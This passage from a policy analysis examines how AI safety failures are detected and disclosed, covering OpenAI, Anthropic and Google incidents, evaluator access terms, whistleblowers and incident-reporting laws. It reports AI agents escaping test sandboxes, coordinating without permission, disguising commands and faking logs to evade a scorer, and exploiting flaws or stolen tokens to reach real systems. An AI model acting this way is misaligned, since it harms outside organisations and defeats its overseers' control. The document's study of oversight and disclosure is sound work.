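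The test was partly to blame. Some of its tasks were probably impossible, and OpenAI had given the agents a lot of time and computation to attempt them. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that 93% of the tasks agents discussed with one another came from the hardest 22%. A policymaker who had read only the July statement might have concluded that developers should store test answers more securely. After the August findings, it makes more sense to ask how developers check for impossible tasks and what they do when agents start cooperating without permission.

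### What OpenAI left out, and who checked

Forlini notes that OpenAI still did not publish the prompt it had given the agents. She also found OpenAI's report less technical than Hugging Face's late-July report, which contained code and evidence from Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI did not name one outside service where the agents had used a user account to store stolen material, calling it "Organization 1".

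Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that they described as often unreliable. They could not experiment on the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it. METR took no fee but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

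OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report except a general description of the terms. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, down from over 100 in the private version, and removed some figures to protect intellectual property. METR stated that, except in the places it marked, OpenAI had cut nothing important to METR's conclusions. This assurance carries some weight because METR's reputation depends on it, but outsiders cannot check it.

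The limits on scope were more serious than the redactions. OpenAI restricted the investigation to the period from June 26 to July 13, which left out the events of May and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The investigators also agreed not to examine how OpenAI had handled the incident or whether its planned fixes were adequate. They did not see OpenAI's report before it came out, so they did not confirm its account of the earlier warnings. The security company CrowdStrike validated key findings, but it was working for OpenAI and assisting its lawyers.

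Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that the researchers had done a good job but had hardly touched on OpenAI's organisational failures. The reports support his criticism. They state that staff saw the agents' message board on June 27 and let the test continue, but do not explain who made that decision, what the rules were, or why the information still had not reached the people in charge of incident response a week later. OpenAI wrote that it was reviewing those processes separately.

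METR worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. It acknowledged that this worry had affected its judgment calls in drafting and editing, though it stood by its conclusions. It also called the arrangement an excellent precedent, which it was compared with a developer investigating itself. But the arrangement still depended on an invitation from the developer, while air crash investigators do not need one from the airline.

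### Anthropic's reviews of old transcripts

Anthropic found most of its failures by reviewing records of past tests. On July 30, 2026, it disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. According to Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue*, the instructions said the models had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside company that helped run the tests had left them connected. Anadolu Agency reported that the incidents dated back to April and that in one of them a malicious software package ran on 15 systems.

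Anthropic did not name the three organisations. It reported that one unreleased model stopped its attack when it realised the target was real. Anthropic called this encouraging, though it said it needed to do more testing. The observation may well be correct, but Anthropic had an incentive to include it, and without the transcripts outsiders could not judge how clearly the model had recognised its mistake.

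Anthropic reported another cybersecurity incident in September and a group of less severe cases on October 9. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) quotes the company's account of how it found them. Anthropic's reviewers began in July with cybersecurity tests in which the models should have had no internet access. They then searched a much wider range of tests, including those that deliberately allowed internet access, for incidents as serious as those from the summer. When they found none, they looked for milder ones.

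The October cases went beyond the visas and murder mentioned in headlines. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes one in which Claude Mythos Preview got an error from a university's public analysis tool, found a flaw in the server and used it to run its own commands and finish the calculation. In another, Claude Mythos 5 took access tokens from the settings of a local government's property map and used them to query data available only for a fee. A different model was supposed to stop before submitting a form but submitted it several times, expecting another confirmation page. Anthropic regarded most of this as persistence, meaning the model worked around an obstacle when it should have stopped.

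One case arose while an Anthropic researcher was using the model for ordinary internal work, so a search limited to formal tests would have missed it.

Anthropic wrote only that a model had submitted a real government form several times, so the public learned the scale of the visa case from the State Department. According to PJ Media, a department official said 19 of the 20 applications were from August 2025 and the other was from May 2026.

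Anthropic also assessed the severity of its own cases. In the Philadelphia test, Claude's instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information but not submitting forms. Anthropic judged from the transcript that Claude was producing example content, not trying to deceive anyone, but said this view might change with further analysis. It has since cut off live internet access for its internal tests, a bigger response than one would expect to harmless mistakes.

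OpenAI carried out a similar review. In late September it disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with websites run by the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. OpenAI said it had notified affected organisations.

### How long disclosure took

The table gives the main dates for five cases. The first is OpenAI's early warning in May, which became public only as part of the Hugging Face story. A dash marks a date missing from the table's sources.

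| Case | Occurrence | Detection by the developer | Notice to the affected party | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents first reach the internet through the shared server | By May 26, 2026 | About May 26, 2026 | – | August 2026 |
| OpenAI's agents breach Hugging Face | July 11–13, 2026 | July 19 (alert) and July 20 (link to Hugging Face), 2026 | July 20, 2026 | July 21, 2026 (Hugging Face's own notice: July 16) |
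| Anthropic's models enter three organisations' systems | From April 2026 | Probably July 2026 | – | July 30, 2026 |
| Anthropic's model submits visa applications | August 2025 and May 2026 | Late September 2026 | October 8, 2026 | October 9, 2026 |
| Anthropic's model sends a false homicide tip | July 18, 2026 | September 28, 2026 | October 7, 2026 | October 9, 2026 |

In both October cases, most of the delay came before Anthropic knew anything was wrong. It told the police about the false tip nine days after finding it. Most of the visa applications went unnoticed for about 13 months, and the State Department heard about them within roughly two weeks of their discovery. Anthropic found both problems through a review it could have done earlier, so the detection dates mainly reflect when it chose to do that review.

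In May, some OpenAI staff knew almost immediately that agents were getting onto the internet, but the public did not hear about it until more than two months later, after another company had reported a break-in. Once OpenAI had connected its agents to that break-in, it took one day to publish. Developers may publish faster when outsiders already know something, but this is a single comparison. The May event also looked much less serious at the time than it does now, and few companies in any industry announce every odd test result.

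Detection dates also depend on what a developer counts as detection. OpenAI's responders had found the agents' message board by June 27, but the company dates its discovery of the Hugging Face incident from the alert on July 19. Both dates are defensible, because the breach had not yet happened in June. But a developer that wanted to look quick could date detection from when a senior person understood the problem rather than when an engineer first saw it, and outsiders could not tell without seeing internal messages.

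The developers published within a day or two of telling an affected party. This gave the Philadelphia police just enough time to meet Anthropic, find the tip and prepare a statement. An organisation with fewer staff might have heard from reporters before it had finished checking its own records.

The table contains only failures that became known, which makes the delays look shorter than they are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer finds half its failures after one month and the other half after two years. A table compiled six months after the first failure would include only the quick discoveries and show an average delay of one month, while the true average would be 12.5 months. The visa applications from 2025 are in the table because Anthropic searched old transcripts, and a developer that did not search would have no such row.

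The selection also favours companies that disclose nothing. Every row concerns OpenAI or Anthropic, and an expert cited by Mint suspects that leading developers have had other incidents that they have not detected or not disclosed. METR's earlier work gives this some support. According to The Decoder, it had already documented dozens more incidents of agent misbehaviour across all the major AI companies in a separate report. METR wants developers to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the company's own investigation.

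## Failures revealed by evaluators, journalists and employees

The public can learn about safety failures beyond those that developers choose to publish. Outside evaluators study some models and internal records, journalists receive tips, and employees sometimes speak out when they leave. All of them know less than the developer, and evaluators and employees have usually signed contracts that restrict what they can say.

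### What evaluators may see and publish

Evaluators learn about failures mainly through access that developers grant them. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and those models' unedited written reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. METR concluded that the companies' agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it very hard to stop.

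The companies had no right to approve the public report, as they had under some of METR's earlier agreements. They could still redact their own information, and any of them could withdraw silently before agreeing to the release, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and then left. METR mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. It also dropped some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to the assessment, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Leaving out weak claims is normal editorial caution, but a regulator would want the comparisons when deciding which company to inspect first.

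METR needs developers' cooperation but not their money. In August it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. However, it sometimes has to ask for cooperation repeatedly. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that METR and Redwood first planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face breach. They ended up spending six, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on their last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data.

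Evaluators can also check a developer's own account of its risks. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions and showed METR five passages it had redacted from the public version of a risk report.

Government institutes work under similar constraints. The UK AI Security Institute tests leading models, often before release, but it is not a regulator and depends on voluntary agreements with developers for access. The institute said early on that it would share findings with developers and publish selected results, leaving out proprietary, sensitive or security-related information. Its public funding makes it less dependent on the companies than a small nonprofit is, but a government may be reluctant to embarrass a company whose investment it wants or whose models it uses.

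Tests before release, whoever runs them, also show only how a particular model behaves in those tests, and reveal little about what other models have already done inside the company. An evaluator could have tested every model OpenAI released in the first half of 2026 without learning that the company's agents were leaving one another messages on a shared server.

### The embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators are supposed to fill this gap by working inside the company, with access similar to an employee's. When Dario Amodei proposed them in September 2026, he said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators published as late as October 5. Anthropic replied that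 this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

The companies worry that evaluators will take trade secrets to rivals. One of the people said that the measures under discussion included having staff watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. The concern is reasonable, but a trade secret can also be evidence of risk. An evaluator might find, for example, that agents ignore limits because a new training method rewards them for finishing a task by any means. That method may be both the company's most valuable secret and what other developers most need to know about.

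Anthropic announced more generous terms for METR later in October, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on November 16. The newsletter writer thezvi quotes many of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The table compares some of these arrangements with METR's pilot.

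| Arrangement | Access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot at four developers | Best internal models and non-public information | No company approval, but companies could redact their information or withdraw |
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk teams, excluding customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can question publicly |
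| SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of one risk report | Anthropic must approve publication |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, for four months | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce, which will examine OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, tests and results, for six weeks | No public results about models used only internally |

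METR's terms at Anthropic come closest to what Amodei promised. OpenAI's terms are narrower, and thezvi argues that they do not meet Sam Altman's pledge to match Anthropic on employee-level access. The assessors cannot read OpenAI's internal messaging system, and OpenAI limits which staff they can talk to. METR asked to analyse internal incidents such as the Hugging Face breach, but the agreed assessment covers misbehaviour in a single large training run, which OpenAI acknowledges is less than METR proposed. By thezvi's reading, none of the four organisations will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

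Apollo also agreed to publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The restriction protects OpenAI from mistaken gossip, but an evaluator who hears about an incident in conversation and finds no record of it may have to leave it out.

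The choice of evaluator also raises a conflict-of-interest problem. Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Faculty, Accenture's AI business, leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic will pay for this work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Accenture may do an excellent job, but it has more to lose than METR from a damaging report.

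### Google's silence and the newspaper that ended it

Evaluators sometimes learn of a failure and tell only the developer. In May 2026 the Israeli company Irregular was testing one of Google's Gemini models for hacking skills. It asked the model to retrieve information from a fictional company, but a real company had the same name, and Irregular had unintentionally left internet access open. The model guessed passwords until it got into a real company's service. In two other runs, it found login details in public repositories and used them to enter other companies' systems.

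Irregular told the affected developers about the problem in late July. Google confirmed the three break-ins on September 18 (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*), about four months after they happened and seven weeks after it learned of them. Anews' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026) relays the Wall Street Journal's account that Google disclosed them only when the newspaper asked. Google had, however, contacted the affected companies, and a spokesperson told reporters that it had notified the authorities, as Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports.

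Google argued that the incidents did not need to be disclosed publicly because they had caused no harm. It said the model had stopped each time it detected that the systems were real, and compared the episode to a bug bounty, in which a company rewards outsiders for finding security flaws. The comparison is weak because a company with a bug bounty has invited people to look for flaws. Jack Cable, who runs the AI security company Corridor, objected that the underlying problem was models going out of bounds and carrying out real cyberattacks.

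Even if Google was right about the harm, other people could have learned from the case. According to Anews, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 kept going after suspecting that its target was a real company, while OpenAI's model believed that its target was part of the simulation. Researchers would like to know why one model stopped and another did not. Outsiders cannot check Google's account without the transcripts, and the same is true of Anthropic's similar claim in July about one of its own models. Google also did not name the model and said only that it was not its latest, according to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*.

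On August 5, more than six weeks before Google's confirmation, Meta had published a statement about a similar test by Irregular. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports Meta's claim that its model had neither escaped a secure test environment nor carried out an advanced cyberattack. This may well be true, since a model does not have to escape an environment that is already connected to the internet, or use an advanced attack when the password is easy to guess. But Meta chose a standard that its case met, much as Google did by emphasising harm. The important difference is that people could question Meta's standard in August, but could not question Google's until a journalist intervened.

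The four developers' cases also shared a cause that was hard to see in any single case. Irregular said the same security issues were behind the Gemini incidents and those at other developers. A source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on testing procedures and safeguards. This would suggest that regulators should check the companies that run tests as well as those that build models.

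Journalists cannot search a developer's logs, so they need a source, a document or a visible trace. By September, three of Irregular's clients had disclosed incidents, which made Google an obvious company to ask. A failure at a developer that tests its own models in private would be much harder to find. Reporters also depend on the company for many details, and other outlets can introduce errors when they repeat a story. The Hindustan Times headline described Gemini's victims as "AI companies", although Google had not identified them.

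### Employees who speak out

Employees can learn about a failure without the developer's permission to investigate, because they may have witnessed it. Their public disclosures range from documents that anyone can check to predictions.

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a post on X that got over 115 million views within about a day. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* reproduces his main accusations, that neither company was acting responsibly and that AI's developers sincerely think it might wipe out humanity before the decade ends.

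Coxon did not reveal a particular failure, although the press called him a whistleblower. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of competitors. He expected pressure to race would lead companies to cut corners or skip steps in oversight. He also said that models now detect when they are being tested, which was true but already public. His post was mainly a general warning about risk, and nobody can verify it as they could a claim that a particular agent broke out of a particular test.

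Coxon made one factual claim that outsiders could partly check. He wrote that executives and senior researchers sound more measured in the press than in private, where he had heard them express fear. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct. The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings* quotes Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Hubinger also said Anthropic did not yet have a plan. His reply supports Coxon's account of what some insiders believe, but it does not show that they are right, since two people at the same company may share the same mistaken assumptions.

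Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested. This is good evidence that he was sincere, though he still held equity in OpenAI. Anthropic responded that it would keep testing its models aggressively for dangerous capabilities and that it wanted to work with the industry on the pace of releases. The Straits Times reports that lawmakers reacted more broadly than they had to earlier warnings from AI company staff, even though Coxon offered them few new facts.

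In an earlier case, in May 2024, the news site Vox published details of exit documents under which departing OpenAI employees could lose their vested equity if they criticised the company. The documents could be compared with OpenAI's public statements, and the company soon said it would release former employees from the non-disparagement terms. A general warning without such specific evidence might have given OpenAI nothing definite to answer.

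A more recent dispute involved the evaluators. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe OpenAI dismissed them for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. According to thezvi, all three had been closely involved with METR's work on the Hugging Face breach. Outsiders do not know exactly what the employees shared, so cannot tell whether OpenAI was enforcing a reasonable rule or punishing useful candour. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

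### Whistleblower protection

California's SB 53, the frontier AI law that Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, protects employees who report dangers if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken the law or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The statute defines a catastrophic risk by outcomes such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

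The developer may not retaliate against these employees, or use a contract to prevent them from reporting to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. If an employee shows in court that the report contributed to a punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who used it.

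Coxon's post would probably have fallen outside SB 53, because he worked on pretraining, addressed the public and described no specific danger that his employer had created. Balesni and Korbak may have had the right kind of job, but the law does not protect disclosures to outside evaluators. It is also uncertain whether the law would protect someone at Google who reported the Gemini break-ins, because guessing a password is far less serious than a catastrophe. That person might have a better claim under California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report suspected illegality to the government but does not give them a general right to contact a newspaper.

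The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would go further. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it with members of both parties in May 2025, and the House has a companion bill. It would protect contractors as well as employees. It would cover reports about security lapses that could let someone steal AI technology, or about a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger. Workers could report to Congress as well as to regulators, and a worker who won a case could get their job back and double back pay. Without it, no federal statute specifically protects people who report AI dangers that break no existing law.

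### Public incident databases

Incident databases collect cases from all these sources. Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, usually by linking to a news article. Editors decide whether the report describes actual or near harm involving an AI system, and group reports about the same event under one number. The database passed 1,000 incidents in 2025. Stanford University's AI Index used it to count 233 incidents for 2024, about 56% more than for 2023.

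The AI Incidents Monitor, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, relies mainly on software to scan large numbers of news articles, pick out those that seem to describe an AI incident or hazard, and group articles about the same event. It can process far more articles than volunteer editors can, but it cannot find an event that no journalist has covered. Its totals are not comparable with the AI Incident Database's.

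Neither method gives a reliable trend. Suppose AI systems cause 1,000 incidents every year, and journalists report 10% of them one year and 20% the next. The database's count doubles from 100 to 200, although the systems are no more dangerous. Late disclosure also changes the figures for past years. Before October 2026, a database based on press reports could not have included Anthropic's visa applications from August 2025. Editors must also decide whether to count the four developers' failures in Irregular's tests as one incident with a common cause, four incidents, or one incident for each company a model entered.

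Failures inside companies are especially likely to be missing from the public record. METR's collection of agent misbehaviour, which The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* puts at 44 cases, includes faked results. A faked test result usually harms nobody outside the company, so there is no outside victim to contact a reporter.

Wei and Heim consider public databases a good first step, but find that they often lack the information needed to learn from an incident. Most of the top contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society rather than from the companies that hold the logs. The US database of dam failures, by contrast, draws on federal programmes, engineers and professional organisations. Eight of the nine safety-critical industries Wei and Heim studied have reporting systems that go beyond independent databases.

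## What the law requires developers to report, and to whom

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that require frontier developers to report certain safety failures to officials, even if no journalist or evaluator has heard of the failures. The laws set different deadlines and require different amounts of detail. The three state laws cover very few events, and California officials concluded that the Hugging Face breach was not one of them.

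### The four laws compared

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows on January 1, 2027. The EU's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026. Its Code of Practice details how they can comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the Code's safety chapter. Meta has not, so it must show by other means that it complies with the Act, as Kodama and Chen explain in *Frontier AI safety regulations* (2026).

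The table lists New York's penalties and annual reports as Governor Kathy Hochul announced them when she signed the law in December 2025. A dash marks a detail missing from the table's sources.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Same threshold, if the model is developed, deployed or operating in New York | Frontier developers | Developers of models deployed in the EU and trained with at least 10^25 operations, unless the AI Office grants a waiver |
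| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident, same definition | Critical safety incident, same definition | Serious incident, including some cybersecurity breaches |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours in some cases | – | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
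| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour cases, an appropriate authority such as the police | An office within the Department of Financial Services | – | European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| What the public sees | Anonymised annual summary from 2027 | Annual reports by the office | – | No routine publication of reports |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, for large developers only | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | – | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

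Because the three states use the same definition, New York's shorter deadline will bring officials the same kinds of report sooner. New York seems to be preparing to enforce its law. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* notes that the state has already launched an online portal and that its attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on November 17, 2026. Illinois goes further than the other two states in checking compliance. Tam's *United States*, an overview of the new rules by a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, reports that Illinois will require annual independent compliance audits from 2028.

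SB 53 requires every company that trains a frontier model to report critical safety incidents. Press accounts often describe it as a law for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, but that threshold applies to the requirement to publish a safety framework. The penalty clause that Kodama and Chen quote also covers only these large companies, so a small frontier developer that hid an incident would break the law without risking this fine. For a large company, the maximum fine of $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million.

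Under the statute's reporting section, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, a California report need only give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident was associated with internal use of a model. Companies that have signed the EU's Code must also supply the chain of events, a root cause analysis, and the corrective measures they have taken or recommend. They must send an update at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

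This difference would have affected what officials learned about the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI linked its agents to the breach on July 20, so SB 53's 15-day deadline would have expired on August 4, three weeks before OpenAI and METR published their investigations. OpenAI then thought the agents had acted only to get the answers to a test. New York's 72-hour deadline would have expired on July 23, when OpenAI knew even less. SB 53 allows a developer to amend its report when it learns more but does not require it to. A short deadline helps officials respond to an emergency, but they will often learn the cause only if the law also requires a later report.

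### The Hugging Face breach under SB 53

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill in nearly its final form, lists them as follows:

1. Unauthorised access to, modification of or theft of a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury. (Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model.)
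2. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

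The breach injured nobody, so it was not reportable under the categories for weights or loss of control. Even if the agents had copied OpenAI's unreleased model to a server abroad, the weights category would not have applied, because it covers the theft of a frontier model only if someone gets hurt.

The agents behaved in ways that the law includes in its definition of catastrophic risk, which covers cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control. But the breach came nowhere near the casualties or the $1 billion in damage that the definition also requires. A fall in a company's share price would not count towards the damage.

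The remaining question is whether the agents deceived their developer. They disguised some of their commands, and Mission Local reports that they faked parts of their activity logs, but METR thought they were hiding from an automated scorer, not from OpenAI's staff. A lawyer could argue that a developer's automated checks are part of its monitoring, so deceiving the scorer is deceiving the developer. But it is odd to say that the agents subverted monitoring when OpenAI was not running the check they expected.

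The agents also defeated a real control when they escaped from the sandbox, but they did so by exploiting a software flaw rather than through deception.

The breach is not exempt from SB 53 just because it began in a test. The law excludes only evaluations designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking ability. Arnold and Llerena think the requirement that the incident happen outside such an evaluation is arguably met. Mission Local summarises the law as covering incidents outside an evaluation, which makes the exclusion sound broader than it is.

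They consider the last requirement, materially increased catastrophic risk, the hardest to satisfy, because the breach injured nobody and did limited financial damage. The sentence could require the deception itself to demonstrate the increased risk, and a few disguised commands do not demonstrate much. If the whole episode counts, one could point to about 700 agents taking part in an attack that nobody had asked for. The definition also gives no baseline for the increase, and almost any improvement in a model's abilities could be said to increase the risk somewhat.

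On August 10, 2026, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. METR and OpenAI published most of the evidence about deception 16 days later, but the office did not change its position. In September, a spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Snow's reading of the law is plausible, but it does not bind a court, and the state's attorney general is investigating the breach.

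The high threshold resulted partly from bargaining. According to the committee's analysis, legislators responded to the bill's opponents by limiting certain categories to events that cause harm. Under the earlier wording, a loss of control that injured nobody would probably have been reportable. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, said at the August hearing that it was "no secret" that no frontier company had met the reporting thresholds when the law passed. She added that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

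The deception category has a further problem, which Arnold and Llerena compare to the chicken and the egg. Officials want reports so that they can find out whether a model deceived its developer and how dangerous the deception was, but the developer has to answer both questions before it knows whether to report. The developer also has a reason to decide that no report is required, and officials will probably never review that decision because they will not know it was made.

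### The same breach under European law

OpenAI notified EU authorities of the breach, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI. The Code treats a serious cybersecurity breach as reportable in its own right, so it does not matter that nobody was hurt or that the agents may not have deceived OpenAI. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that the Act required a report in this case but may not in future ones.

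A likely reason is that the Act focuses on products. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that the duty to report serious incidents begins when a company places a model on the market. OpenAI never released the model mainly responsible for the breach, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which was not a research prototype, also took part, and that may have been enough to trigger the duty. If only unreleased models had taken part, OpenAI would have had a better argument that it did not have to report the breach to the EU.

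The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how this rule applies when a model escapes from a supposedly closed test and affects real systems. Lawmakers and legal experts are debating whether to amend the law.

In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to agents that had taken over a German wiki in May. OpenAI filed an incident report with the EU, although the agents had stolen nothing and nobody had shown any measurable harm. TNW notes that no deadline clearly applies to such a case, because the Code sets its deadlines by type of harm. A developer that waited six months to report a harmless but alarming takeover might therefore have missed no specific deadline, though the Act requires reports "without undue delay".

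GovAI mainly criticizes what happens after a developer files a report. The EU does not require an independent investigation, nor does it require developers to share what they have learned with the rest of the industry. OpenAI's notice may have helped officials in Brussels, but other developers had to rely on what OpenAI and METR chose to publish.

### Who can read the reports

SB 53 exempts critical safety incident reports from the California Public Records Act, so the public cannot obtain them through a records request. The Office of Emergency Services or the attorney general may send a report to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but neither has to. Before doing so, they must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. CalMatters, a nonprofit news site, notes that even legislators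 may receive a redacted version.

From January 1, 2027, the office must also send the Legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The law does not separately require the report to be published, although agencies' reports to the Legislature are normally public.

There are so few frontier developers that an anonymous summary will probably contain little detail. If the office reviewed one incident in a year, any useful description would identify the company, so the office might publish only the number of incidents. If the first report counts only events that met the threshold, that number could be zero for the year of the Hugging Face breach. A voter who saw that figure might reasonably but wrongly conclude that nothing important had gone wrong.

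Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they specify, large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* explains that developers file these summaries through the same confidential portal as incident reports. The summaries may be the state's best regular source on unreleased models, but only staff with a specific need to know can see them. The law also does not include them among the documents it expressly allows the office to share. Arnold and Llerena find such restrictions confusing, since a state agency often lacks the expertise to act on the information and the federal government may need it.

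The state has good reasons to keep some of this confidential. OpenAI's agents exploited a flaw that criminals could also have used if the state had published the details before anyone fixed it. A useful report also explains what engineers knew and when, and Hoefer points out that this could be as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to a safety researcher. If developers expected every report to become public, their lawyers would write the reports, and officials would learn less.

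But these arguments are about detailed reports, which California does not require. A date and a plain statement that agents escaped from a test would rarely reveal a trade secret. Secrecy also protects officials, because nobody outside government can tell whether they ignored a warning. And it keeps information from other developers, who are not on SB 53's list of possible recipients. Four developers had similar failures in tests run by Irregular. If one had reported the problem to California in confidence, the law would not have required the state to warn the other three.

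Publicity can also improve an investigation. Arnold and Llerena observe that many of the best questions about the Hugging Face breach came from academics, sceptics and employees of OpenAI's competitors, who could ask them only because OpenAI had published something.

A compromise would be to publish the developer's name, the date and the type of failure after a short delay, and to keep the technical details confidential. SB 53 already does something like this for the safety documents that developers publish. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe the kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full version for five years. A similar rule for incident reports would still discourage some candour, because many companies will fear the publicity more than the release of technical details. But it would let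 the public check whether officials had responded.

### Disclosure duties in general US law

No general US law requires AI developers to disclose dangerous behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm, as CNA, a Singaporean broadcaster, explained in a September 2026 guide. Some older laws apply to AI companies as well as other companies, but lawmakers wrote them mainly for cases where a company had been attacked or had misled someone.

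All 50 US states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal information. This duty generally falls on the organisation that held the data. If an agent stole customer records from a shop, the shop would have to tell its customers, but the agent's developer might have no duty under these laws.

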